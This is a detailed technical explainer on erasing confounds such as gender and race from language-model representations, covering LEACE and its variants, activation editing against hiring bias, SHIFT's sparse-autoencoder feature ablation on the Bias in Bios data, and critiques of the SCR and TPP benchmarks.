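He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises whenever a two-valued target and a two-valued confound are correlated. Most nurses are women, so a score that is higher for nurses and treats the sexes alike within each profession will be higher for women on average, which LEACE does not allow. The edited activations must therefore either lose their linear information about profession or reveal gender among people of the same profession. This may partly explain why the gap returned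 when the BERT profession classifier was retrained.

TC-LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, removes the covariance with the confound separately within each target class. In the example above, gender varies only along the second activation within each profession, so TC-LEACE would remove that activation and keep the one that carries profession. They tested the method on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and a chest tube as the confound. Doctors insert these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, and 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. LEACE made collapsed lungs harder to detect, while the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the lost accuracy and left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

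TC-LEACE needs examples of all four combinations of gender and profession, as does Klein's confound-erased probe, which removes the difference between men and women in the same profession. In the ambiguous set, gender never varies within a profession, so neither method has a gender difference to measure.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce SPLICE, which explicitly protects the target. It removes the representation's covariance with the confound and leaves its covariance with the target unchanged. As they made "professor" and "male" coincide more often in training, SPLICE outperformed LEACE by a growing margin on balanced test data. On the ambiguous set, SPLICE's two requirements contradict each other because the edit would have to delete and preserve the same vector.

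*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) assumes that the target and confound lie along perpendicular directions and estimates both directions together. Even if the assumption is right, the method can't determine which direction belongs to which concept when the two have identical labels.

### Finding gender somewhere else

A developer can avoid this problem by learning the confound's direction from other data, in which the confound varies independently of the target. In the two-dimensional example, the developer might have texts in which men and women are equally likely to be nurses. The difference between the average woman and the average man then lies along (0, 1), and erasing that direction leaves only the component of the activation that carries profession. A probe trained on the edited ambiguous set would be 84.1% accurate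 on all four cells, including the two on which the original probe scored 9.0%.

The other data need gender labels but not profession labels. Pairs of texts that differ only in gender can replace the gender labels. The network must also represent gender the same way in both datasets.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried this on hiring decisions. They gave language models real IT résumés under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with otherwise identical résumés.

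With simple prompts, the four open models tested showed less than 2 percentage points of racial bias. The bias increased when the prompts included a company's name, location and description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's bias in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 points to 11. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed 6 to 9 points of bias when they answered only yes or no. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's company description made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

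To find the directions, Karvonen and Marks used a separate synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios, such as hiring and lending, in which only the person's demographics vary. At each layer they:

- averaged the activations over all words for each group, for example men and women;
- subtracted one average from the other and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation;
- scaled the result to a unit vector u;
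- computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.

They then edited the activations at every layer and every word while the model read the résumé:

v′ = v − (v · u_race − b_race)·u_race − (v · u_gender − b_gender)·u_gender

If women average 12 along the gender direction and men 8, for example, the gender part of the edit moves everyone to 10. This is a form of affine concept editing, the method from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which moves activations relative to a chosen reference point rather than zero. The reference point matters because zero may be far from any value the network normally produces. In early trials, setting the directions to zero worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

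After the edit, bias was typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in two settings where it had reached 7.6 points before the edit. In one, a harder setting, the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the other, the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The university result shows that the edit did more than remove the effect of particular names, because the directions came from data that had nothing to do with universities.

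The cost to general ability, measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU, varied a lot between models:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. These checks are weak evidence that the models still judged applicants well, because an exam doesn't test how a model evaluates résumés, and the acceptance rate could stay the same while different people were accepted. The résumés also didn't include a record of who deserved an interview. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that the edit removed the confound's effect than that it preserved the target.

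The edit is also cruder than LEACE. Karvonen and Marks rescaled the difference between the groups but not the activations they removed it from, so the groups' averages generally still differ a little after the edit. A probe might still detect race or gender in the edited model, even though the model's decisions barely depended on them.

### Later evidence on hiring

Several studies confirm the original bias without testing the edit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) ran an automated search for biases on the same résumés and found a preference for women in five of seven models. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models preferred women in Japanese-language applications, and an instruction to ignore name and gender did not remove the preference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models and found that the direction of the bias can change. OpenAI's models favoured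 white applicants by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. With an edit that moves everyone to a midpoint, the developer doesn't need to know which group the model favours.

But equal decisions don't show that race has disappeared from the activations. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name. The model approved both groups at the same rate, although the difference between their average activations grew through most of the network. Adding this difference back at a sensitive middle layer reversed nearly all the decisions. They added it at 5 to 40 times its natural size, so the result is better evidence that race could affect the decisions than that it normally does. Still, a model that treats applicants equally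 under one prompt may contain the information about race it would need to discriminate under another, which would fit what happened when Karvonen and Marks added company details.

### When the direction does not transfer

The least encouraging evidence comes from *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), a slightly earlier study of two small models. Nguyen and Tan trained a set of directions on pairs of applicants to find the part of the activations that carries race. Copying one applicant's activations along these directions into the other's was supposed to produce the decision the model would have made if the name alone had changed. In Gemma 2B, this worked for up to 85% of pairs.

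They then replaced each applicant's activations along these directions with the average over all races. On university admissions, this reduced their bias score from 13.54 to 5.75 (zero means equal treatment, and the maximum is 50). The directions learned from admissions also reduced the score on hiring, from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edited model rejected nearly everyone, with acceptance rates falling from 37–44% to 1–5%. The bias score fell too, but only because there were too few acceptances for the rates to differ much between races.

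Nguyen and Tan conclude that the model represents race differently when the format changes. Their edit may also have contributed to the result. It replaced 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions at a single layer, and a subspace that large could easily hold information about grades or about how to answer the question. Karvonen and Marks instead moved activations along two directions at each layer of much larger models. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, so a developer would have to test the edit on the prompts the model will actually receive.

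Transfer is harder to check for a classifier trained on the ambiguous set. Nguyen and Tan could replace an applicant's name and see whether the decision changed. Klein's similar test, swapping the gendered words in a biography, works only for confounds that people know how to edit.

### Confounds without labels, and confounds that are evidence

All these methods assume that somebody has named the confound, but they don't always need a label for each person. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) replaced such labels with the text of users' profiles on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and erased the directions associated with that text. This reduced gaps between groups, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy, while erasing random directions did almost nothing. A developer must still have a reason to think the profiles contain the confound. With SHIFT, a person must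 instead recognise the confound among the classifier's features.

Erasing the whole confound is sometimes a mistake. A model that expects a plumber to be "he" is relying on a stereotype, but gender is part of the meaning of "waitress". Holstege and colleagues measured how strongly stereotypical and factual gender associations affected the odds of "he" over "she" in Llama models, on a scale where 1 means no effect. In Llama 3 8B, LEACE reduced the stereotypical effect from 3.98 to 0.88, but also cut the factual effect from 19.02 to 7.68. SPLICE, which was given scores for the factual association to protect, reduced the factual effect only to 13.43. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual effect from 15.71 to 24.27.

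Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, let the user specify which causal effects of a protected attribute to remove and which the task justifies keeping. This requires a causal diagram and a judgement about each path. For the chest X-rays, the judgement depends on what the classifier is for. A tube is good evidence of a collapsed lung when counting past cases in an archive. But if the aim is to find patients who need treatment, a classifier that relies on the tube will mostly find those who have already been treated.

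## How does SHIFT remove a confound nobody named in advance?

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) lists the features that contribute most to a trained classifier's output. A person then reads the list and removes any feature that a profession classifier shouldn't need. This person has to understand the task but, unlike someone using concept erasure, doesn't have to suspect a particular confound beforehand.

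Marks and colleagues applied it to the biographies in five steps:

1. They trained a classifier on the ambiguous set.
2. They estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on that same set, and kept the features above a threshold.
3. They inspected each of these features and decided whether it was relevant to telling professors from nurses.
4. They ablated the features they had judged irrelevant.
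5. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the ambiguous set with those features still ablated.

SHIFT does not change the language model's weights. The classifier is a linear probe on the fifth of Pythia-70M's six layers, and its input is the average activation over all the words of a biography. The SAEs cover the word embeddings and three places in every layer. Ablating a feature in an early layer changes what the later layers compute, including the activations that the probe reads.

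### Ranking features by their effect

The ranking uses the classifier's loss on a biography, m = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in this loss when researchers force the feature's strength a to a different value and let the rest of the network run as usual:

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

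Here x_clean is the input, "do" marks the forced change, and a_patch is the feature's strength on a second, contrasting input. In a grammar task, the two inputs might be "The teacher" and "The teachers". The biographies didn't come in such pairs, so Marks and colleagues set a_patch to zero, which means the forced change ablates the feature. Swapping "he" and "she" would have created pairs, but someone would have had to suspect already that gender was the confound.

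Pythia's 19 SAEs contain more than 600,000 features between them, and the exact formula needs an extra run of the network for every feature on every biography. A cheaper estimate, attribution patching, assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as the feature's strength changes:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a at a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient ∂m/∂a for every feature at once. The estimate is poor when the loss curves a lot between the two values. Integrated gradients, a more expensive method, averages the gradient over N points between them:

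IE ≈ (1/N) · Σ (∂m/∂a at a = α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The sum runs over α = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N − 1)/N, and Marks and colleagues used N = 10.

Suppose a feature for "she" has a strength of a = 4 in a female nurse's biography, and the classifier's probability of "nurse" depends only on this feature, as 1/(1 + e^−a). The probability is then 98.2% and the loss is 0.018. Setting the feature to zero lowers the probability to 50% and raises the loss to 0.693, so the feature's exact effect on the loss is 0.675.

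At a = 4 the gradient is only −0.018, because the classifier is already so confident that a slightly weaker "she" would hardly change its output. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by −4 and gets about 0.07, roughly a ninth of the true effect. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over strengths from 0 to 3.6 in steps of 0.4, which gives −0.194, and multiplies that by −4 to get about 0.77. This is 15% too high, but close enough for a ranking.

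Marks and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects of some in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients. They summed each feature's effects over all the words in a biography, then averaged the totals over biographies. 67 features exceeded their threshold.

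The ranking can't separate features for nursing from features for womanhood, but it reduces more than 600,000 candidates to few enough for a person to read in a day.

### Judging 67 features

For each feature, the researchers looked at the passages from The Pile where it was most active and at the words it made the language model more likely to write. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they kept it. A third showed no clear pattern in the passages, but it promoted "himself", "beard" and "bald".

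"Sparse Feature Circuits" judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and kept the other 12. Most of the 67 were for gendered pronouns and names, and a few were for nursing, science and academia.

People found the features on this list unusually easy to understand. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from an online community of machine-learning researchers to rate features from 0 to 100 for interpretability. The 30 features with the largest effects on the biographies classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random SAE features and 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons. These ratings measure how clear a feature seemed to the rater, not whether the rater understood it correctly.

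The people who sorted the 67 features had also designed the ambiguous set, so they knew the confound was gender. SHIFT doesn't require that knowledge, and a feature for women's first names would probably look out of place to anyone. But the experiment doesn't show how someone who didn't know the confound would have sorted the features. It would be easy to test this by giving them to people who know only that the classifier is supposed to detect professions.

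### What each comparison isolates

Marks and colleagues tested the resulting classifier and several others on the balanced set. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the average profession accuracy on the two cells missing from the training data, calculated from the first two columns as before.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Missing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
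| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 52.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

Ablation alone raised accuracy on the missing cells from 24.5% to 84.5%. It also lowered accuracy on the two cells in the training data from about 99% to 92.5%, as expected, because gender had perfectly predicted the label for those people.

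Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network. But this control is weak because most SAE features are inactive on most texts. Ablating 55 features drawn at random from the list of 67 would have been a harder test of the researchers' judgement.

The feature skyline comes closer to that test. A skyline is a comparison that uses information the method itself isn't allowed to use. This one also ablates 55 of the 67 features, but it replaces the person's opinion with measurements on labelled examples of all four groups, picking the features that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. SHIFT matched it on profession and gender. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because any two selections of 55 features from the same 67 share at least 43.

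SHIFT also had the higher worst-group accuracy, 76.0% against 62.9%, but the 62.9% is hard to reconcile with the rest of its row. If the four groups are equally large and the two missing cells average 84.2%, neither of those cells can be below 68.4%. The other two average 92.8%, so neither can be below 85.6%. Either the groups differed in size or one of the published figures is wrong, so I would put no weight on SHIFT's apparent win here.

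The neuron skyline tests whether SAE features are the right units to ablate. It uses the same forbidden information to pick 55 neurons and sets each to its average value. The resulting classifier still detected gender almost as well as profession. Marks and colleagues say this is because the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for detecting profession. They had first tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

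However, the comparison may have been unfair to neurons. In the team's grammar experiments on the same model, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the network's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. If gender is spread across as many neurons as grammar, 55 may have been too few. The team also counted every coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, whereas the sparse descriptions that Arora and colleagues later found used only neurons in the feed-forward layers.

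Concept bottleneck probing describes the target in words and ignores the confound. It requires neither SAEs nor inspection. The researchers chose 20 words related to the task, such as "nurse", "clinic", "tenure" and "dissertation". They took Pythia's activation for each word and subtracted the average of all 20. They then described each biography by its cosine similarity to each of the 20 vectors, and trained a probe on those 20 numbers alone. The probe reached 83.3% on profession, most of the way to SHIFT's accuracy, with very little work. Its gender accuracy stayed at 60.1%, perhaps because Pythia's vector for a word like "nurse" is somewhat feminine.

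The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with correct profession labels, so it shows how well a probe can do when the labels tell the concepts apart. SHIFT with retraining matches the oracle on average and is about three points behind on the worst group.

### Why the same labels help the second time

The first round of training on the ambiguous set produced a gender detector. The second round used the same labels and improved the profession detector. The labels still fit both concepts equally well, but the ablation had changed which concept was easier to read from the activations.

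The two-dimensional example, where the original probe's score was T + 4N, shows how this works. Suppose that ablation reduces the strength of gender from 2 to 0.2 and leaves the noise as it was:

| Probe | Score | Accuracy when T and N agree | Accuracy when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before ablation | T + 4N | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Original, after ablation | T + 0.4N | 73% | 61% |
| Retrained, after ablation | T + 0.04N | 85% | 83% |

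After ablation, the old probe still gives its larger weight to an activation that is now nearly all noise. Retraining the probe on the same labels changes its weights to (1, 0.2), which removes most of that noise and most of the remaining gender signal from its output.

Retraining could also backfire in this example, increasing the relative influence of gender if the ablation had weakened profession by a larger factor than gender. That didn't happen with Pythia, where retraining lowered gender accuracy slightly further, from 54.0% to 52.0%. The ablation had contributed 26.6 of the 31.2 points gained in profession accuracy. Retraining mattered more when Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger model Gemma-2-2B. There, ablation raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 95.0%.

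LEACE would have erased profession along with gender. SHIFT avoids this because its directions come from SAEs that were trained on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, where many women aren't nurses. So the information that separates the two concepts comes from outside the ambiguous set. There is some disagreement about whether this counts as using disambiguating data.

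### The dispute over general text

SHIFT uses no disambiguating labels, and in the Pythia experiment the balanced set served only for testing and for the skylines and oracle.

A commenter on *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024), the post that set out the general problem, objected that both the SAEs and the researchers' interpretations of them relied on The Pile. The commenter expected the interpretations to work mostly because The Pile contains passages about people such as female professors, which would make SHIFT closer in spirit to the relaxed version of the problem.

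Marks replied that the inspection didn't depend on The Pile. Marks strongly expected that people could interpret the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone, but conceded that this might be harder in larger models with subtler behaviour.

The direct test would be to show people the same 67 features with passages from only the ambiguous set and see whether they cross out the same 55. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

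*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique of the original experiment, provides some indirect evidence. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the SAE for the word embeddings. Ablating only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

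Marks is probably right about the inspection step in this experiment. At the embedding stage, the network has not yet combined any words, so a feature's strength depends only on the word at that position, and it can't respond to "she" only when "she" is a nurse. For these ten features, the ambiguous biographies would have been nearly as informative as The Pile, because "she" activates a feature equally in both. The words a feature promotes are further evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of passages, because researchers can calculate the feature's direct effect on the next word from the network's weights.

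The reply doesn't address the other half of the objection, how the SAEs were trained. An SAE trained only on male professors and female nurses might still separate "she" from "nurse", because they are different words. But in later layers, where activations reflect whole sentences, it would likely merge two concepts that always occur together, because one combined feature would describe both at a lower total strength, which SAE training rewards. Rerunning SHIFT with such an SAE would show how much the general text contributes, but nobody seems to have published an attempt at this either.

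The hard version of the problem allows such text, so SHIFT still qualifies. The dispute matters more for predicting where else the method would work. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks gives the example of a pneumonia classifier whose positive X-rays all come from one hospital and whose negative ones all come from another. Fixing the data could mean moving sick patients between hospitals. SHIFT might help, but it would need an SAE that represents illness separately from the hospital's equipment, and that probably requires many X-rays from elsewhere. For biographies, ordinary web text happened to serve this purpose. Marks also advises developers to try to get better data first, since that is often simpler than using interpretability.

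### How easy the experiment was

Gender is an unusually easy confound to remove because a few words reveal most of it. Without using SAEs, the critique of the experiment deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the ambiguous biographies and trained a probe on an early layer of Pythia. The probe reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, the same deletion gave 86.5%.

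De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting such words left much of the gender gap in place, but they compared men and women across 28 occupations, some with similar vocabularies. Nurses and professors, by contrast, are easy to tell apart once the strongest gender clues are gone.

Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, which a developer would have learned from the list of features. The experiment is therefore better evidence that SHIFT can reveal a confound than that ablating features is the best way to remove one. Similarly, the critique's objection is that the dataset is too simple, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

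A developer would also have trouble knowing whether the ablation had worked. Every figure in the table comes from the balanced set, which a developer who needed SHIFT wouldn't have. On biographies like those in the training data, they would only see accuracy drop from about 99% to 92.5%. This could happen because the classifier had stopped relying on gender or because the ablation had damaged its ability to recognise professions.

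This makes the uninspected parts of the network more of a concern. SHIFT leaves the SAEs' error terms in place, along with every feature below the threshold, and either could contain more of the confound. In the grammar experiments, removing the error terms from the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the model, so they are not just noise. In the biographies, they seem to have contained little usable gender information, since the retrained probe detected gender only 52.0% of the time, but finding this out again required the balanced set.

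Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards. Later work has ablated SAE features in larger models. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller) reduced stereotypes about professions in Gemma-2-9B without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups from names. Larger models need larger SAEs, which are expensive to train, but a developer can reuse them for many tasks.

Inspecting the features may be the hardest part of SHIFT to extend. Marks suggests choosing between two classifiers that always agree by interpreting the influential features of both and preferring the classifier with fewer suspicious ones. This works only if a person can tell which features are suspicious, and Marks expects this step to fail when choosing between features for "true" and "true according to smart humans".

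## Does feature ablation hold up on other models and data?

The original SHIFT experiment covered one pair of occupations, and people had to read every influential feature. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a language model read the features instead, which let them test many SAEs on more data. They used Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, and called the task spurious correlation removal (SCR).

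The experiments used biographies from two pairs of occupations (professors and nurses, and architects and journalists), where gender coincided with occupation. They also used Amazon reviews from pairs of product categories, such as books and CDs, where the category coincided with the reviewer's rating. An ambiguous set might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs. Probes of Pythia recognised product categories poorly, so the Amazon experiments used only Gemma.

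### A language model as the judge

Karvonen and colleagues trained a probe on each ambiguous set and ranked the SAE's features by their contribution to it:

contribution = (d · w) × (a₊ − a₋)

Here d is the feature's direction, w is the probe's weight vector, and a₊ and a₋ are the feature's average strengths on the two classes. The formula needs only one SAE, at the layer the probe reads. The contributions of all features add up to the gap between the two classes' average scores, apart from the SAE's error term.

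Claude 3.5 Sonnet then saw, for each top feature, five passages where the feature was most active and the words the feature promoted most. It used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how related the feature was to each concept on a list. The researchers ablated the features it rated as unrelated to the target.

To check the judge, the team labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at the disagreements and revised the instructions. Afterwards the agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

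κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and c is the share expected by chance. If both raters called half of the features gender-related, c would be 0.5, so a kappa of 0.44 would mean that they agreed on 72% of features, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean 79%. The researchers treated anything above 0.4 as reasonable, which is a low threshold for a judge that decides which features to delete. Agreement may be lower on new features, because the team apparently measured it on the same examples they had used to revise the instructions.

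### How much of the gap ablation closed

The SCR score compares the accuracy gained by ablation with the largest gain available:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_oracle − A_original)

All three accuracies are for predicting the target on the balanced set. A score of 0 means ablation brought no improvement, and 1 means it matched the oracle. The original SHIFT experiment on Pythia would score 0.86 before retraining.

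The table shows accuracies, in percent, before and after ablation with the best SAE for each pair. The last column, calculated from the columns before it, is the target accuracy on the two combinations missing from the training data.

| Model and pair | Target | Target accuracy | Confound accuracy | Missing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, professor/nurse | Profession | 72 → 91 | 77 → 52 | 45 → 89 |
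| Pythia, architect/journalist | Profession | 63 → 88 | 86 → 53 | 27 → 85 |
| Gemma, professor/nurse | Gender | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 | 28 → 68 |
| Gemma, architect/journalist | Gender | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 | 39 → 89 |

Gemma's probes relied mostly on profession, so removing gender could not have improved them much. Karvonen and colleagues instead removed profession, which turned the probes into gender detectors. This still fairly tests whether ablation can separate the two concepts, and it may even be a harder test, because profession, unlike gender, can't be identified from a short list of pronouns and titles.

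The researchers also adjusted the problem to suit the test. With large training batches, Gemma's probe had a gender accuracy below 55%, and smaller batches gave a more even mixture of the two concepts. They kept only pairs of concepts for which the probe reached at least 60% accuracy on both. This filter makes sense for comparing SAEs, but it excludes probes that almost completely ignore the target concept. They also needed the balanced set to identify the best SAE, and a developer whose labels can't separate the concepts wouldn't have one.

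One result does strengthen the case for SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that most of SHIFT's effect comes from features for single words, and Karvonen and colleagues confirmed this for SAEs of the original type. But a single TopK SAE, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, reached 90% on profession at the layer the probe reads, where activations already reflect context. Good features for gender therefore exist beyond the word embeddings, although the task is no harder than before.

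### The fast version uses confound labels

Asking Claude to judge every feature takes time and money, so Karvonen and colleagues also offered a version without this step. It trains a second probe to predict the confound and ablates the features that contribute most to that probe. Across SAEs, the scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81.

That makes the fast version a reasonable substitute for comparing SAEs, but it leaves out the hardest part of SHIFT, because somebody has to name the confound and label examples of it first. Those examples have to come from outside the ambiguous set, where a gender probe and a profession probe would be the same probe. A high score shows that the SAE's features for gender and profession are separate enough that ablating one set leaves the other mostly intact, but not that a judge who had never thought of gender would have chosen those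 features.

Even the slower version gave the judge, Claude, a hint, because the sample answers that came with its instructions listed "gender" as a concept alongside occupations such as nurse and filmmaker. Claude had to recognise gender features but didn't have to suspect that gender was a problem. To test whether Claude could discover the problem itself, researchers would tell it only that the classifier should sort people by profession, and then ask which features don't belong.

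### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels for every text. Karvonen and colleagues introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP) to use ordinary datasets with several classes. TPP trains one probe per class, for example one each for nurse, dentist and architect. It then ablates the features that contribute most to one probe and measures how much each probe's accuracy drops.

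Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij its accuracy after ablating the features chosen for class i. With the signs arranged so that higher is better, the score is

S = mean of (A_j − A_ij) where i = j, minus mean of (A_j − A_ij) where i ≠ j

If ablating each class's features lowered the accuracy of that class's probe from 95% to 65% and that of the other probes from 95% to 93%, the score would be 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. The score is low if ablation barely lowers accuracy or lowers it equally for every probe.

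TPP measures how selective an ablation is, but its classes, such as dentist and architect, never overlap in these data, and plenty of labelled examples tell them apart. A good TPP score is therefore weaker evidence about the ambiguous set than a good SCR score. TPP also has a known flaw in that, without the judge, an SAE with random weights did fairly well on it. The researchers attribute this to about 9,000 of its features being active at once.

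### Do better SAEs separate concepts better?

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included SCR and TPP among eight tests and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. They used the fast version of SCR, with four pairs of occupations and four pairs of product categories, and focused on ablating 20 features.

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together in a hierarchy, scored best on SCR. Most other designs scored worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, perhaps because a larger dictionary splits one concept into many narrow features and ablating 20 features misses some of them. That would be a problem for SHIFT, since a person would have to find all the narrow features. However, the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs didn't appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

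An SAE can improve on other measures without improving on SCR. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a short round of extra training that made SAE features better at detecting concepts but lowered their SCR scores. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a new design did better than TopK on TPP, while TopK did well on SCR. The paper suggests that SCR may favour TopK because SCR sets features to zero, which in a TopK SAE clearly means that a concept is absent.

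*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends abandoning both metrics. Their scores should rise as an SAE trains, and they generally did in the 2024 experiments. But when Chanin ablated 500 features, both scores fell during training. With 10 features, SCR still fell for two of four SAEs.

Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, so each SAE could be checked against the true directions. A perfect dictionary, made from the true directions, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The table gives the rank correlation between SCR scores and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones.

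| Features ablated | Correlation with SAE quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

The fixed number of ablations may explain part of this. If a perfect dictionary stores the confound in one feature, ablating 10 or 500 features also removes nine or 499 others that the probe might need. A person using SHIFT could stop after ablating that one feature.

Chanin's results undermine SCR as a way to rank SAEs, but the accuracies on the balanced set still validly measure each ablation's effect. They are less encouraging for typical SAEs than for the best ones. On a standard 65,000-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin measured an SCR score of 0.174 with 10 features and 0.351 with 500, which means ablation closed only about a sixth and a third of the gap to the oracle, respectively. SHIFT might do better in practice because SCR leaves out the retraining step, which produced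 most of the improvement when Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT on the same model.

A more basic concern is that SAEs may not learn the features SHIFT needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in another artificial test. SHIFT can work with an incomplete dictionary, but only if it includes features for the particular target and confound.

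### Training the SAE on relevant text

If a general SAE lacks the right features, a developer could train it further on text about the subject. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) used five biographies as a search query to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from The Pile, then continued training Pythia's SAEs on this text and repeated the biographies experiment. The figures are percentages on the balanced set.

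| SAEs | Profession | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, one-eighth of the features | 80.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, one-eighth of the features | 89.6 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

Retraining the probe reduces the 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy to half a point. The comparison may also be unfair, because some of the gain may come from how the features were chosen. Muhamed and colleagues chose features using labels from the balanced set, and tried different numbers of features to see which worked best. Their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues published for features that people had chosen.

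When the team kept only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each general SAE's dictionary, ablation left gender accuracy at 68.2%, and retraining the probe didn't lower it. Retraining on the ambiguous set helps only if ablation has weakened the confound enough. Specialised training restored nearly all the lost performance without any new labels, so it could help with subjects that general text rarely covers.

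### Ablating parts of image models

Ablation can also work on image models without SAEs. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) studied CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP represents a picture as a vector, much of which is a sum of contributions from attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of the picture. Because CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, the researchers could search for phrases that describe what each head contributes. Some heads specialised in colours, shapes or places.

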